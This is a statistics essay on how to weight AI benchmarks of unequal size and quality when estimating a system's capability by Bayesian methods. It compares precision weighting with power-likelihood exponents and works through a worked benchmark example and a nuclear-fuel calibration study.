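# Weighting benchmarks of unequal size and quality in a Bayesian estimate of an AI system's capability

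## Benchmark summaries, likelihoods and what an exponent does

Researchers measure what an AI system can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark covers a narrow range of abilities, so an overall estimate has to combine several, and their sizes are very unequal. AIME has 15 competition mathematics problems, MLE Bench has 75 machine-learning contests and SWE Bench Verified has 500 software tasks (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). MMLU, an older test of school and university subjects, has about 14,000 questions. Benchmarks also differ in quality, because some have ambiguous questions or errors in their answer keys.

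Physical scientists face a similar problem in Bayesian calibration, where they adjust the unknown constants of a computer model until its predictions fit the measurements, and state the result as a probability distribution. The measurements often come from several experiments, some with many more data points than others. *Bayesian calibration with summary statistics for the prediction of xenon diffusion* (2023), a study of how gas moves through nuclear fuel, used five such data sets and proposed a way to weight them by size so that the largest would not dominate. The method raises each data set's likelihood to a power. An analyst could apply the same method to benchmark scores. Whether that combines the scores fairly, and whether it uses their reported uncertainties twice, depends on what those uncertainties already contain and on what an exponent does to them.

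### What a published score comes with

A benchmark summary is one AI system's published score on one benchmark, sometimes with a standard error and the number of questions. It seldom includes the answers to individual questions, and the standard error is often missing too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a review of fairness tests on AI hiring tools, found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave a number with no measure of variability. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, gathered results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks into one database. Averaged over the 31 formats in which those results arrived, only 30% of records gave the number of samples behind the uncertainty, and only 23% gave the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

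An analyst can often fill in a missing question count by looking up the benchmark, but the published count may differ from the number of questions used for the score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, compared the sizes that developers report with the files they release. For CyberMetric the two figures were 10,000 and 10,180, a difference too small to matter. Another benchmark reportedly has 47,910 questions, but only 3,000 are public. If a score came from the public questions, using the larger count would make its standard error four times too small.

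Missing settings are a bigger problem. Batzner and colleagues cite two published MMLU scores for the model LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that presents the questions and grades the answers. MMLU has 14,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions accounts for less than half a point on either score. The other fourteen points or so are systematic error, which all the questions from one source share and which more of the same questions would not reduce.

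A second measurement would expose such an error, but there rarely is one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 of 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, which alone may explain a few of those differences.

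Error bars in benchmark summaries can be hard to interpret because they may measure different things. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes a reasoning benchmark of 37 questions and reports two sources of uncertainty in a single-run score. The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.08, and the standard error from having only 37 questions was 0.15, for a combined uncertainty of 0.17. A summary that gave only the spread between runs would therefore report about half the uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, sets a confidence interval or standard error as the minimum and also calls for the number of runs. The same ambiguity arises in physics. The xenon study notes that error bars can describe either scatter in the measurements or uncertainty about the quantity itself, and it adopts the second interpretation.

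### Sampling error, in percentages and in log-odds

Sampling error is the uncertainty in a score that comes from having asked a finite number of questions. To calculate it, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers might have written. Suppose a system would answer a fraction p of the pool correctly, and faces n questions drawn independently. Its score then has the binomial standard error

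√(p(1 − p)/n),

with the observed score standing in for the unknown p. A system that scores 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 questions and 5.7 points on 50. Four times as many questions halve the error.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage of text or the same question in several languages. Miller recomputed standard errors for three benchmarks to allow for such clusters. Two of them were reading tests. The standard error roughly tripled on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, and rose by a tenth on RACE-H. The formula is also unreliable for short tests and extreme scores. A system that answers all 20 questions of a small benchmark correctly gets a standard error of exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with known true accuracy and found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind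 contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

Statistical models of capability mostly work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because percentages bunch up at the ends. Going from 50% to 51% is a small step; going from 98% to 99% halves the number of mistakes. To carry the standard error across, multiply it by the rate at which the log-odds change with p, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). The result is

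1/√(n p(1 − p)).

The factor p(1 − p) has moved from the numerator to the denominator, so the scores that are most precise as percentages are the least precise in log-odds. A benchmark that a system has nearly mastered therefore gives an imprecise estimate of its capability, even though the percentage itself is precise. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or 0.06 in log-odds. At 98%, the standard error is only 0.4 points, but 0.23 in log-odds.

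### From a score to a capability

To compare results from different benchmarks, an analyst needs a link between the score and the capability behind it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use

score = logistic(a(C − D)),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C is the system's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty, both on one number line, the capability scale. When C equals D the expected score is 50%. The slope a fixes how fast the score climbs as capability passes difficulty, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Ho and colleagues fitted this curve to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at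 2.65. They grant that one number cannot really capture a system's abilities and keep it for simplicity.

Solving the link for capability gives C = D + (log-odds of the score)/a. If the difficulty D and slope a are known, each benchmark yields its own estimate of capability, adjusted for difficulty, with standard error 1/(a√(n p(1 − p))).

Bayes' rule is the means of putting such estimates together:

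posterior(C) ∝ likelihood(C) × prior(C).

The prior is the probability distribution for C before the scores are observed, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown quantity. For k correct answers out of n, it is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), apart from a constant factor, where p depends on C through the logistic link.

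The same rule works on p directly. If every value of p was equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for small benchmarks. After 20 correct answers out of 20, it puts p between about 84% and nearly 100% with 95% probability, whereas the binomial formula would leave no uncertainty.

When an analyst has only a summary, an estimate y with standard error s, the usual likelihood is the Gaussian or bell curve exp(−(y − C)²/(2s²)). Independent benchmarks have independent errors, so their likelihoods multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds what stands inside them. The sum of the terms (y − C)²/s² is again a quadratic in C, with 1/s² from each benchmark added up in front of C². The posterior under a flat prior is therefore another bell curve. Its precision, one divided by the variance, is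 the sum of the separate precisions:

1/s²(combined) = 1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + 1/s₃² + …

The product of the likelihoods is centred on the average of the benchmarks' estimates, each weighted by its precision. For a given score, precision grows in proportion to the number of questions, so a benchmark with fifty times as many questions gets fifty times the weight. This weighting follows from multiplying the likelihoods, so no one has to choose it.

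### Raising a likelihood to a power

A power likelihood, also called a tempered likelihood, is a likelihood raised to an exponent w before it enters Bayes' rule. The data set is ignored when w = 0 and counts in full when w = 1. Ibrahim and Chen proposed the idea in 2000 for clinical trials, where doctors want to use data from an earlier trial without trusting it as fully as data from the current one. De Carvalho and Ibrahim (2020), in *On the normalized power prior*, set out the general form, in which several older data sets can each have their own exponent. Lin, Tarp and Evans (2024), in *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood*, compare the exponent to a dial. Unless w = 1, the result is not the probability of the data under the model, and its defence relies on a generalised version of Bayesian updating.

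For a Gaussian likelihood the effect takes one line to derive. Raising exp(−(y − C)²/(2s²)) to the power w multiplies the expression in the brackets by w, which gives

exp(−(y − C)²/(2s²/w)).

This is the curve for the same estimate y with variance s²/w instead of s², so its precision is w/s². *Power priors for replication studies* (Pawel, Aust and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to include an original psychology experiment in the analysis of its replication. The experiment had an effect of 0.21 with a standard error of 0.05, which an exponent of 0.25 would increase to 0.10. *Quantification of empirical determinacy* (Hunanyan, Rue and colleagues, 2021) states the same rule in terms of standard deviations, where multiplying them by f is equivalent to using an exponent of 1/f². The equivalence holds for an exponent fixed in advance. If the analysis has to estimate the exponent, it also needs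 a normalising constant that depends on w, and de Carvalho and Ibrahim show that leaving this constant out distorts the stated uncertainty.

For k correct answers out of n, raising the likelihood p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) to the power w gives p^(wk) (1 − p)^(wn−wk), which is the likelihood of wk correct answers out of wn. The share of correct answers stays the same and the test gets shorter. Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, apply this to patients who did or did not respond to treatment, and treat w times the number of patients as the older trial's effective sample size. For a benchmark, the effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information as the weighted data. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* similarly describes the exponent as the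 fraction of outside patients included.

Giving a benchmark the exponent w therefore amounts to claiming that its standard error is s/√w rather than the published s. Sometimes there is direct evidence for such a correction. Miller's threefold increase in the standard error for DROP is a ninefold increase in variance, so an exponent of about 0.11 on the uncorrected likelihood would have the same effect, and the test's 9,622 questions would count as roughly 1,000 independent ones. An exponent above 1 implies that the standard error is smaller than published. Pawel and colleagues decline to use such values because that would mean treating a study as more informative than it was.

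When several benchmarks each have an exponent, their precisions become w₁/s₁², w₂/s₂² and so on, which still add. Halving every exponent leaves the combined estimate unchanged and widens its standard error by 41%. Only the ratios between the exponents affect the estimate, but their overall level also affects how certain it looks, so anyone proposing a rule for choosing exponents has to justify both.

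*The Influence of Baseline Marijuana Use on Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, which used one drug trial to inform the analysis of another, gives two reasons for discounting data in this way. A very large data set may overwhelm a smaller one that bears more closely on the question, and the samples may differ in their protocols or in the people they recruited. A difference in protocol supports a larger variance because it adds error that the standard error leaves out. Size alone does not, since a large sample that measures the right thing ought to outweigh a small one.

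### Three benchmarks and one system

In an invented example, an AI system has taken three benchmarks, A, B and C (C here is not the symbol for capability), with known difficulties and slopes of 1. The system answers 80% of A correctly and 50% of each of the others, but A is much the easiest, so it gives the lowest estimate of capability after adjustment for difficulty.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Difficulty | Capability estimate | Standard error | Precision | Share of total precision |
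|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 80% | −0.39 | 1.0 | 0.025 | 1,600 | 96% |
| B | 200 | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.141 | 50 | 3% |
| C | 50 | 50% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.283 | 12.5 | 1% |

Adding precisions gives a combined estimate of 1.02 with a standard error of 0.025, almost the same as A's estimate alone. A plain average of the three estimates is 1.5. The gap between the combined estimate and the plain average would be almost half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement between A and B, because B's estimate is more than four standard errors of the difference above A's. An exponent of 1/128 on A's likelihood would cut A's precision to 12.5, the same as C's, but it would also treat A's 10,000 questions as if there were only 78.

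Benchmark A has 96% of the precision, and there are four positions on whether it should determine the estimate. The stated-precision view is that it should, because each score's standard error already measures how informative the score is. Supporters of equal influence would give each benchmark an exponent that offsets its size, so that a long test has no more influence than a short one. Supporters of learned weights would estimate the exponents from the data, or choose them by a criterion such as how well the combined model predicts new results. Supporters of modelled errors would keep every exponent at 1 and add the missing sources of error to the model, mainly a between-benchmark variance, τ², for the disagreement that sampling error does not explain.

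## The case for taking each score at its stated precision

The simplest position on benchmark A is that its 96% share is correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods without raising any of them to a power. Suppose the benchmarks are independent, their scores are unbiased, and the assumed link from capability to score is right. Then the product of the likelihoods is the joint probability of the data, and the posterior uses all the information the scores contain about capability. Raising a likelihood to a power below 1 discards some of that information.

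Cameron, Hartig and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in calibrating models with multiple unbalanced constraints*, make this argument about ecosystem models, which may be calibrated on a few hand measurements of vegetation and thousands of automatic sensor readings. Modellers often reweight such data so that each set counts equally, or weight each set by the inverse of its size. Cameron and colleagues object that the information in one data set cannot depend on whether a sparser one is also present, so only its own reliability should matter. They add that reweighting throws away data that could improve the model and lets the analyst decide how closely the model should fit each data set.

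In the running example, the exponent of 1/128, which made A's 10,000 questions count as 78, was chosen to match C. If nobody had run C, B would be the smallest benchmark and the exponent would be 1/32. A's questions would then count as about 312, even though A itself had not changed. A similar problem arises if A's makers publish it as two tests of 5,000 questions each. Under equal shares, the two halves would together have twice the influence of the undivided test. Multiplying likelihoods gives the same answer either way, because two precisions of 800 add up to 1,600.

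### The precision-weighted average

With a flat prior and Gaussian likelihoods, the posterior is proportional to exp(−½ Σ (yᵢ − C)²/sᵢ²), where yᵢ is the capability estimate from benchmark i and sᵢ its standard error. The peak is where the derivative with respect to C is zero, so Σ (yᵢ − C)/sᵢ² = 0, and solving for C gives

C = Σ (yᵢ/sᵢ²) / Σ (1/sᵢ²).

This is the inverse-variance average. For the three benchmarks it comes to (1,600 × 1.0 + 50 × 1.6 + 12.5 × 1.9)/1,662.5 = 1.02, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,662.5, or a little over 0.02.

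The same formula follows without Bayes' rule. A weighted average of independent estimates, with weights aᵢ that sum to 1, has variance Σ aᵢ²sᵢ². At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one benchmark to another leaves the variance unchanged. This requires aᵢsᵢ² to be equal for all benchmarks, so each weight must be proportional to 1/sᵢ². The plain average of the three estimates, 1.5, has a standard error of 0.106, more than four times that of the precision-weighted average. If sampling error is the only error, averaging the benchmarks equally gives a less precise estimate than running only 600 of A's questions.

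Inverse-variance weights are standard in meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. *Subgroup comparisons within and across studies in meta-analysis* (2025) notes that they match sample-size weights when every standard error is the same constant divided by √n and the studies differ only by chance. Benchmarks do not meet the first condition, because the precision of a capability estimate, a²np(1 − p), depends on the slope a and the score p as well as the number of questions n. With a slope of 1, even without any exponent, a score of 98% on 1,000 questions gets about the same weight as a score of 50% on 78.

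A score's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its standard error, so a benchmark whose stated standard error is half the true value gets four times its proper weight. Taking scores at their stated precision is defensible only if the stated standard error covers all the sampling error, and published figures often leave some out.

### Questions that come in groups

Grouped questions are one common cause. Besides the two reading tests, Miller recomputed the standard error for MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating each problem and its translations as one cluster raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Survey statisticians express the effect as a multiplier on the variance, the design effect:

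1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per group and ρ the correlation between the results of two questions from the same group.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. After a small mathematics model answered the problems, Qiu repeatedly drew 100 of them, changing only the number of templates they came from.

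| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Share of ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 51% |

The first figure exceeds 95% because the templates came from a limited pool, which reduces the spread. The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout. With Qiu's estimate of 0.74 for ρ, the design effect for ten variants per template is 7.7, so 100 questions have an effective sample size of 13. No matter how many variants a developer generates from 100 templates, their effective sample size can't exceed 100/0.74, or 135.

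Correlations are much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, where Qiu's median estimate is 0.034. But its 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories, and even a weak correlation matters in groups that large. If the tasks were spread evenly over the repositories, and the repositories represented software in general, the design effect would be 2.4 and the 500 tasks would carry about as much information as 210 independent ones.

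Corrections calculated from the benchmark itself need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu took 40 tasks from only two repositories and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. Taking ρ from ten other systems' public results instead raised this to about 95%. An analyst who has only benchmark summaries for one system can therefore use other systems' results to make the correction.

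### Repeated runs

Language models generate answers partly at random, so a second run of the same test usually gives a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve configurations. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness.

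Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

(V + W/K)/n.

V is the variance between questions in the system's chance of success, W is the average variance between answers to the same question, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the contribution from W. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs for each of two prompts. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so there was little variation for more runs to average out. For the median model, unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. But an analyst who treated a model's 495 answers under one prompt as answers to 495 independent questions would get an interval half the correct width, and so give the score four times the correct weight.

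Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the noise between runs is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' result because Wang studied differences between two models on the same questions, where the difficulty the models share cancels out. That difficulty does not cancel in a capability estimate from one system's score. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, 0.3, and caution that randomness between runs would matter more at higher temperatures.

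Some evaluators make the opposite mistake and report only the spread between runs, which was about half the full uncertainty on *Watson & Holmes*. For one agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the spread between runs was 1.1 points and the binomial standard error was 2.2. Using the smaller figure would give a single-run score almost four times its proper weight. According to Wang, Terminal-Bench, a leading test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, bases its confidence intervals on this spread alone. The spread would be the right measure if the analyst cared only about the tasks in the benchmark, but an estimate of capability is meant to hold for other tasks too. The binomial standard error already includes the randomness between runs, because for answers marked right or wrong V + W equals p(1 − p).

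The spread between repeated runs can vary widely. The technical report for *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, gives a standard deviation over three runs that averages 0.2 points or less on the larger benchmarks and 3.1 on AA-LCR-Ar. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, the standard deviation ranges from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. Three runs are too few to estimate any one of these figures precisely. If scores vary normally, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one, and a weight based on the observed value could be nearly forty times too high. *DecoyCount* pools its estimates across models for this reason. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching tasks with three runs each, reports the standard error an analyst needs, which accounts for both the choice of tasks and the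 variation between runs.

### Small tests

The bell curve is a poor approximation on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and found that the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, worked about as well as the Beta posterior when the questions were independent. For clustered questions, Miller's correction was not enough at these sizes, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage throughout.

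A perfect score is the worst case for an inverse-variance average. In percentages, its standard error is zero, so that benchmark would get all the weight. In log-odds, both the estimate and its standard error are infinite, so it would get none. Multiplying the binomial likelihoods themselves, instead of the bell curves that approximate them, avoids this problem. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the likelihood is p²⁰, where p is the probability of a correct answer. With a slope of 1, that is about one in a million if capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 0.08 if capability is 2 units higher and 0.38 if it is 3 units higher, and it approaches 1 beyond that. The perfect score thus rules out low capabilities but gives almost no information about how high the true one is. The calculation needs only the score and the number of questions, with no extra exponent to adjust the benchmark's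 weight.

### What AI Cartography weights

Researchers already use inverse-variance weights to estimate the abilities of AI systems, though they do not always apply them to benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 AI models to the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. Fitting every question at once would have taken too much computation, so they drew a small set of questions from each benchmark and fitted a statistical model with one general ability and a specific ability for each benchmark. They repeated this 400 times with new draws, each time estimating every AI model's abilities and the standard errors of those estimates. They then averaged the estimates of each ability across the repetitions, weighting each by 1 over its squared standard error.

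The method therefore weights each repetition, with different weights for each AI model and ability, to reduce the influence of draws that happened to contain uninformative questions. No benchmark has a weight of its own. A benchmark's influence on the estimate of general ability depends on how many of its questions went into each draw and how well those questions separate strong models from weak ones. Its full length does not matter, so the method does not apply an exponent to offset it.

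Hardy and colleagues state the assumption this average requires, that all the repetitions estimate the same quantity. This is reasonable for repeated draws from the same six benchmarks, but it is a much stronger assumption about three benchmarks from different makers. Their standard error for the average, 1/√(sum of the weights), is harder to defend as a measure of uncertainty about ability, because it treats the repetitions as independent evidence although they all reuse one fixed stock of answers. Running 1,600 repetitions instead of 400 would roughly halve the standard error without adding any new answers.

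### Sampling error as the only error

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents reproduce the results of experiments on people, rejects inverse-variance weights for two reasons. The first is that evaluators could increase a study's weight by simulating more participants. For ordinary benchmarks, an accurate standard error largely prevents this. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, unlimited runs would raise the precision of the median model's score by only a third, and extra variants of a template soon stop adding precision. The second reason is harder to answer. Meta-analysis assumes that all studies estimate one shared quantity, but a benchmark suite covers distinct tasks, so a single very precise study could hide an agent's failures on the rest.

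Taking each score at its stated precision assumes that sampling error is the only error. This requires that all the benchmarks measure the same capability, that the analyst has their difficulties and slopes right, and that no benchmark has a flaw that affects all its questions alike. In statistical terms, the between-benchmark variance is zero. Cameron and colleagues do not expect real data to meet these conditions. In their simulations, unequal sizes did no harm unless the model or the data contained a systematic error, and they advise modeling that error.

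In the running example, if A's difficulty were wrong by 0.1, the combined estimate would be wrong by almost 0.1, or four times its stated standard error, and adding questions would not reduce this error. The disagreement among A, B and C is also direct evidence against the assumption that sampling error is the only error. If that assumption were true, the chance of three benchmarks disagreeing this much would be about one in 800,000.

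## The case for equal influence: a nuclear-fuel calibration weighted by data-set size

A benchmark's size is a poor guide to how informative it is about capability when most of the error isn't sampling error. Suppose systematic errors are about equally large on every benchmark and much larger than the sampling errors. Then a benchmark with 10,000 questions is hardly more informative than one with 200, and giving every benchmark the same influence is close to correct.

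*Bayesian calibration with summary statistics for the prediction of xenon diffusion*, from the Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, has the simpler aim of keeping the largest data set from dominating. It divides each set's contribution by the number of points in the set.

### Five data sets on nuclear fuel

Fission in a reactor's uranium dioxide fuel produces xenon gas, which makes the fuel swell and conduct heat less well. To predict how fast the gas moves, the team used Centipede, a program that simulates defects in the fuel's crystal structure. Centipede has 183 uncertain parameters, of which the team kept the 24 that matter most. The team then gave each of the four diffusion data sets its own values for two poorly documented operating conditions, which brought the total number of parameters to 30.

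The measurements came from experiments published between 1958 and 1998. The raw data were mostly unavailable, so the team had only a value and an error bar for each point. The largest set measures the fuel's oxygen content and has 104 of the 170 points, or 61% of the unweighted data. The other four measure how fast uranium or xenon diffuses and have between 8 and 32 points each.

### From weights to exponents

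The rule gives data set d, with N_d points, the weight

α_d = (1/N_d) / Σ (1/N_j),

where the sum runs over all the data sets, so the weights add up to 1. The team multiplies each set's log-likelihood by its weight and by D, the number of data sets. Multiplying a log-likelihood by a number is the same as raising the likelihood to that power, so the exponent is

w_d = D α_d = H/N_d, with H = D / Σ (1/N_j).

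H is the harmonic mean of the sizes, a kind of average that depends mostly on the smallest values. For sizes of 8, 10, 16, 32 and 104, it is 15.2. Since w_d times N_d equals H for every set, each set counts as 15.2 points. The xenon study does not list the exponents, but they can be calculated from the sizes. In the table, error bars for diffusion are in powers of ten, and those for oxygen content are in atoms per uranium atom.

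| Data set | Quantity | Points | Exponent | Published error bar | Equivalent error bar after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Long | Xenon diffusion at thermal equilibrium | 8 | 1.90 | 0.699 | 0.51 |
| Sabioni and others | Uranium diffusion at thermal equilibrium | 10 | 1.52 | 0.166 | 0.13 |
| Turnbull and others | Xenon diffusion during irradiation | 16 | 0.95 | 0.362 | 0.37 |
| Miekeley and Felix | Xenon diffusion at thermal equilibrium | 32 | 0.48 | 1.06 to 2.77 | 1.5 to 4.0 |
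| Eight other studies | Oxygen content | 104 | 0.15 | 0.00025 to 0.003 | 0.0007 to 0.008 |

The factor D sets the overall level, so that the five sets together count as 76 points instead of 15.2. It also ensures that the rule changes nothing when all the sets are the same size. But it makes the exponents average exactly 1, so whenever the sizes differ, at least one data set gets an exponent above 1.

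The study describes its unweighted run as setting every α to 1. In its own equation, that would raise each likelihood to the fifth power and make every error bar 2.2 times too small. This is probably a slip in the notation, since the weights are supposed to add up to 1. Anyone repeating the run would need α = 1/5 to get the ordinary likelihood.

### Exponents above 1

The rule treats two of the five data sets as more precise than their published error bars indicate. Davies and Long's error bar of 0.699 means the true value could be five times higher or lower, and an exponent of 1.90 in effect reduces that factor to 3.2. Nothing about the experiment justifies this reduction, and the exponent would be only 1.57 without the oxygen set. The team also rescales each set's variance when it generates synthetic data to replace the missing measurements, and applies the exponent on top of that.

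The same data set also shows why the number of points can be a bad measure of information. Its eight values are exactly 100 degrees apart, and the logarithm of the diffusion rate falls on a straight line against the inverse of temperature, to within rounding. Real measurements would scatter, so whoever compiled these values almost certainly read them off a fitted formula and could just as easily have listed four or eighty. That is a good reason not to let the count determine the data set's influence, but it doesn't justify an exponent above 1. If the whole line could be too high or too low by the same factor of five, the eight points carry about as much information as one, and the exponent should be nearer 1/8.

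Counting points also overlooks how precise each one is. The xenon study gives Miekeley and Felix's 32 points as an example of a set that might dominate, but their error bars are very wide. The precisions implied by the published error bars add up to about 9 for those 32 points and 16 for Davies and Long's eight, which measure the same quantity. The smaller set already had more influence, and the weights increase its advantage from a factor of about 2 to a factor of 7. The lower weight happened to agree with the team's judgement that Miekeley and Felix's experiment was slightly less reliable, but the rule would have given the same weight to an excellent experiment with 32 points.

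### What the weights changed

The team ran the calibration with and without weights and found that the posterior distributions mostly agreed. It reports differences for four parameters: the formation energy of uranium dioxide and three attempt frequencies, which describe how often a xenon atom in a particular kind of defect attempts to jump. The largest shift was in one of these frequencies, whose most probable value fell from 5.8 to 4.2 terahertz, or about a tenth of the range the team allowed for it on a logarithmic scale. The most probable values of the other 29 parameters each moved by at most 7% of their range.

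This agreement is weak evidence that weights matter little in general, because the five data sets hardly conflict. Oxygen content depends on only 12 of the parameters, and none of those govern how atoms jump, so the 104 points cannot outweigh the diffusion data in estimating the parameters that do. Each diffusion experiment also has its own two operating conditions, and adjusting them in the fit can account for some of its disagreement with the rest. When benchmarks all estimate one number on a capability scale, no other parameters can account for their disagreements, so any disagreement has to affect the combined estimate.

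A team with several of the same members later took a different approach to some of the same data. *Demonstrate new plasticity models for doped UO2 that capture dislocation mechanisms* (Galvin, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a model of how the fuel slowly deforms under stress. It uses 256 measurements in 31 groups, including the 10 points on uranium diffusion and the 104 on oxygen content. The team estimated a noise level for each group, covering both measurement noise and the model's own error, instead of using the published error bars. The likelihood has no size weights. A group that fits badly loses influence whatever its size, but the noise is still independent from point to point, so a large group that fits well keeps the advantage of its size. The journal article on this work, *Bayesian Calibration of UO2 Creep Rates* (Galvin, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), reports that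 allowing for uncertain experimental conditions and oxygen content resolved apparent disagreements between experiments.

### The rule applied to three benchmarks

To apply the rule to benchmarks, an analyst has to decide what counts as a point. In the fuel data, each point has its own error bar, which is separate from the number of points. A benchmark's standard error, however, already reflects its number of questions. If each benchmark's overall score counts as one point, every data set has a size of 1, every exponent is 1 and the rule changes nothing. The rule equalises the benchmarks' influence only if the analyst takes the number of questions as the size, so that the exponent cancels the extra precision of a longer test.

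In the running example, the sizes are 10,000, 200 and 50, and their harmonic mean is 120. The exponents are 0.012 for A, 0.60 for B and 2.39 for C. Multiplying the precisions of 1,600, 50 and 12.5 by these exponents gives 19.1, 29.9 and 29.9, so the combined estimate is

(19.1 × 1.0 + 29.9 × 1.6 + 29.9 × 1.9)/78.9 = 1.57,

with a standard deviation of 1/√78.9, or 0.11. A's share of the precision falls from 96% to 24%. It is below a third because precision in log-odds also depends on the score. Exponents that equalised the precisions themselves would reproduce the plain average, 1.5.

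C's 50 questions now count as 120, as if someone had run 70 more and obtained the same score. The inflation can be much worse with more benchmarks, because the smallest one's exponent can approach the number of benchmarks. In a suite of 38 benchmarks where one has 15 questions and the others have 1,000 each, the harmonic mean is 367, so the 15 questions get an exponent of 24 and a standard error about five times smaller than the published one.

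Two simple methods keep exponents at or below 1. The first sets each benchmark's exponent to the size of the smallest benchmark divided by its own size, so that every benchmark counts as 50 questions. The second applies the harmonic-mean rule and replaces any exponent above 1 with 1.

| Rule | Exponents for A, B and C | Questions each counts as | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
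| No weights | 1, 1, 1 | 10,000, 200, 50 | 1.02 | 0.025 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.012, 0.60, 2.39 | 120, 120, 120 | 1.57 | 0.11 |
| Smallest size | 0.005, 0.25, 1 | 50, 50, 50 | 1.57 | 0.17 |
| Harmonic mean, cut off at 1 | 0.012, 0.60, 1 | 120, 120, 50 | 1.47 | 0.13 |

Using the smallest size increases the standard deviation by half but leaves the estimate at 1.57, because the ratios between the exponents stay the same. Cutting off the exponents changes those ratios, so C loses influence and the estimate falls.

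Capping the exponents wᵢ at 1 also ensures that the posterior variance is never smaller than the actual variance due to sampling. If benchmark i has precision pᵢ, the posterior variance is 1/Σwᵢpᵢ, but if the questions were drawn afresh many times, the estimate would vary with variance Σwᵢ²pᵢ/(Σwᵢpᵢ)². The second quantity cannot exceed the first when every exponent is at most 1, because wᵢ² is then never greater than wᵢ. Exponents above 1 remove this guarantee. In the example, the harmonic-mean rule gives a standard deviation of 0.113, while sampling alone would produce 0.120. The rule therefore slightly understates the uncertainty, although the method is meant to be cautious.

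None of these standard deviations reflects how much the benchmarks disagree, and they would be the same if all three estimates had been 1.57. The scatter of 1.0, 1.6 and 1.9 around their plain average suggests an uncertainty of about 0.26 in that average, more than twice what the harmonic-mean rule gives. Giving the benchmarks equal influence prevents A from dominating, but it does not measure the error that made A's dominance a problem.

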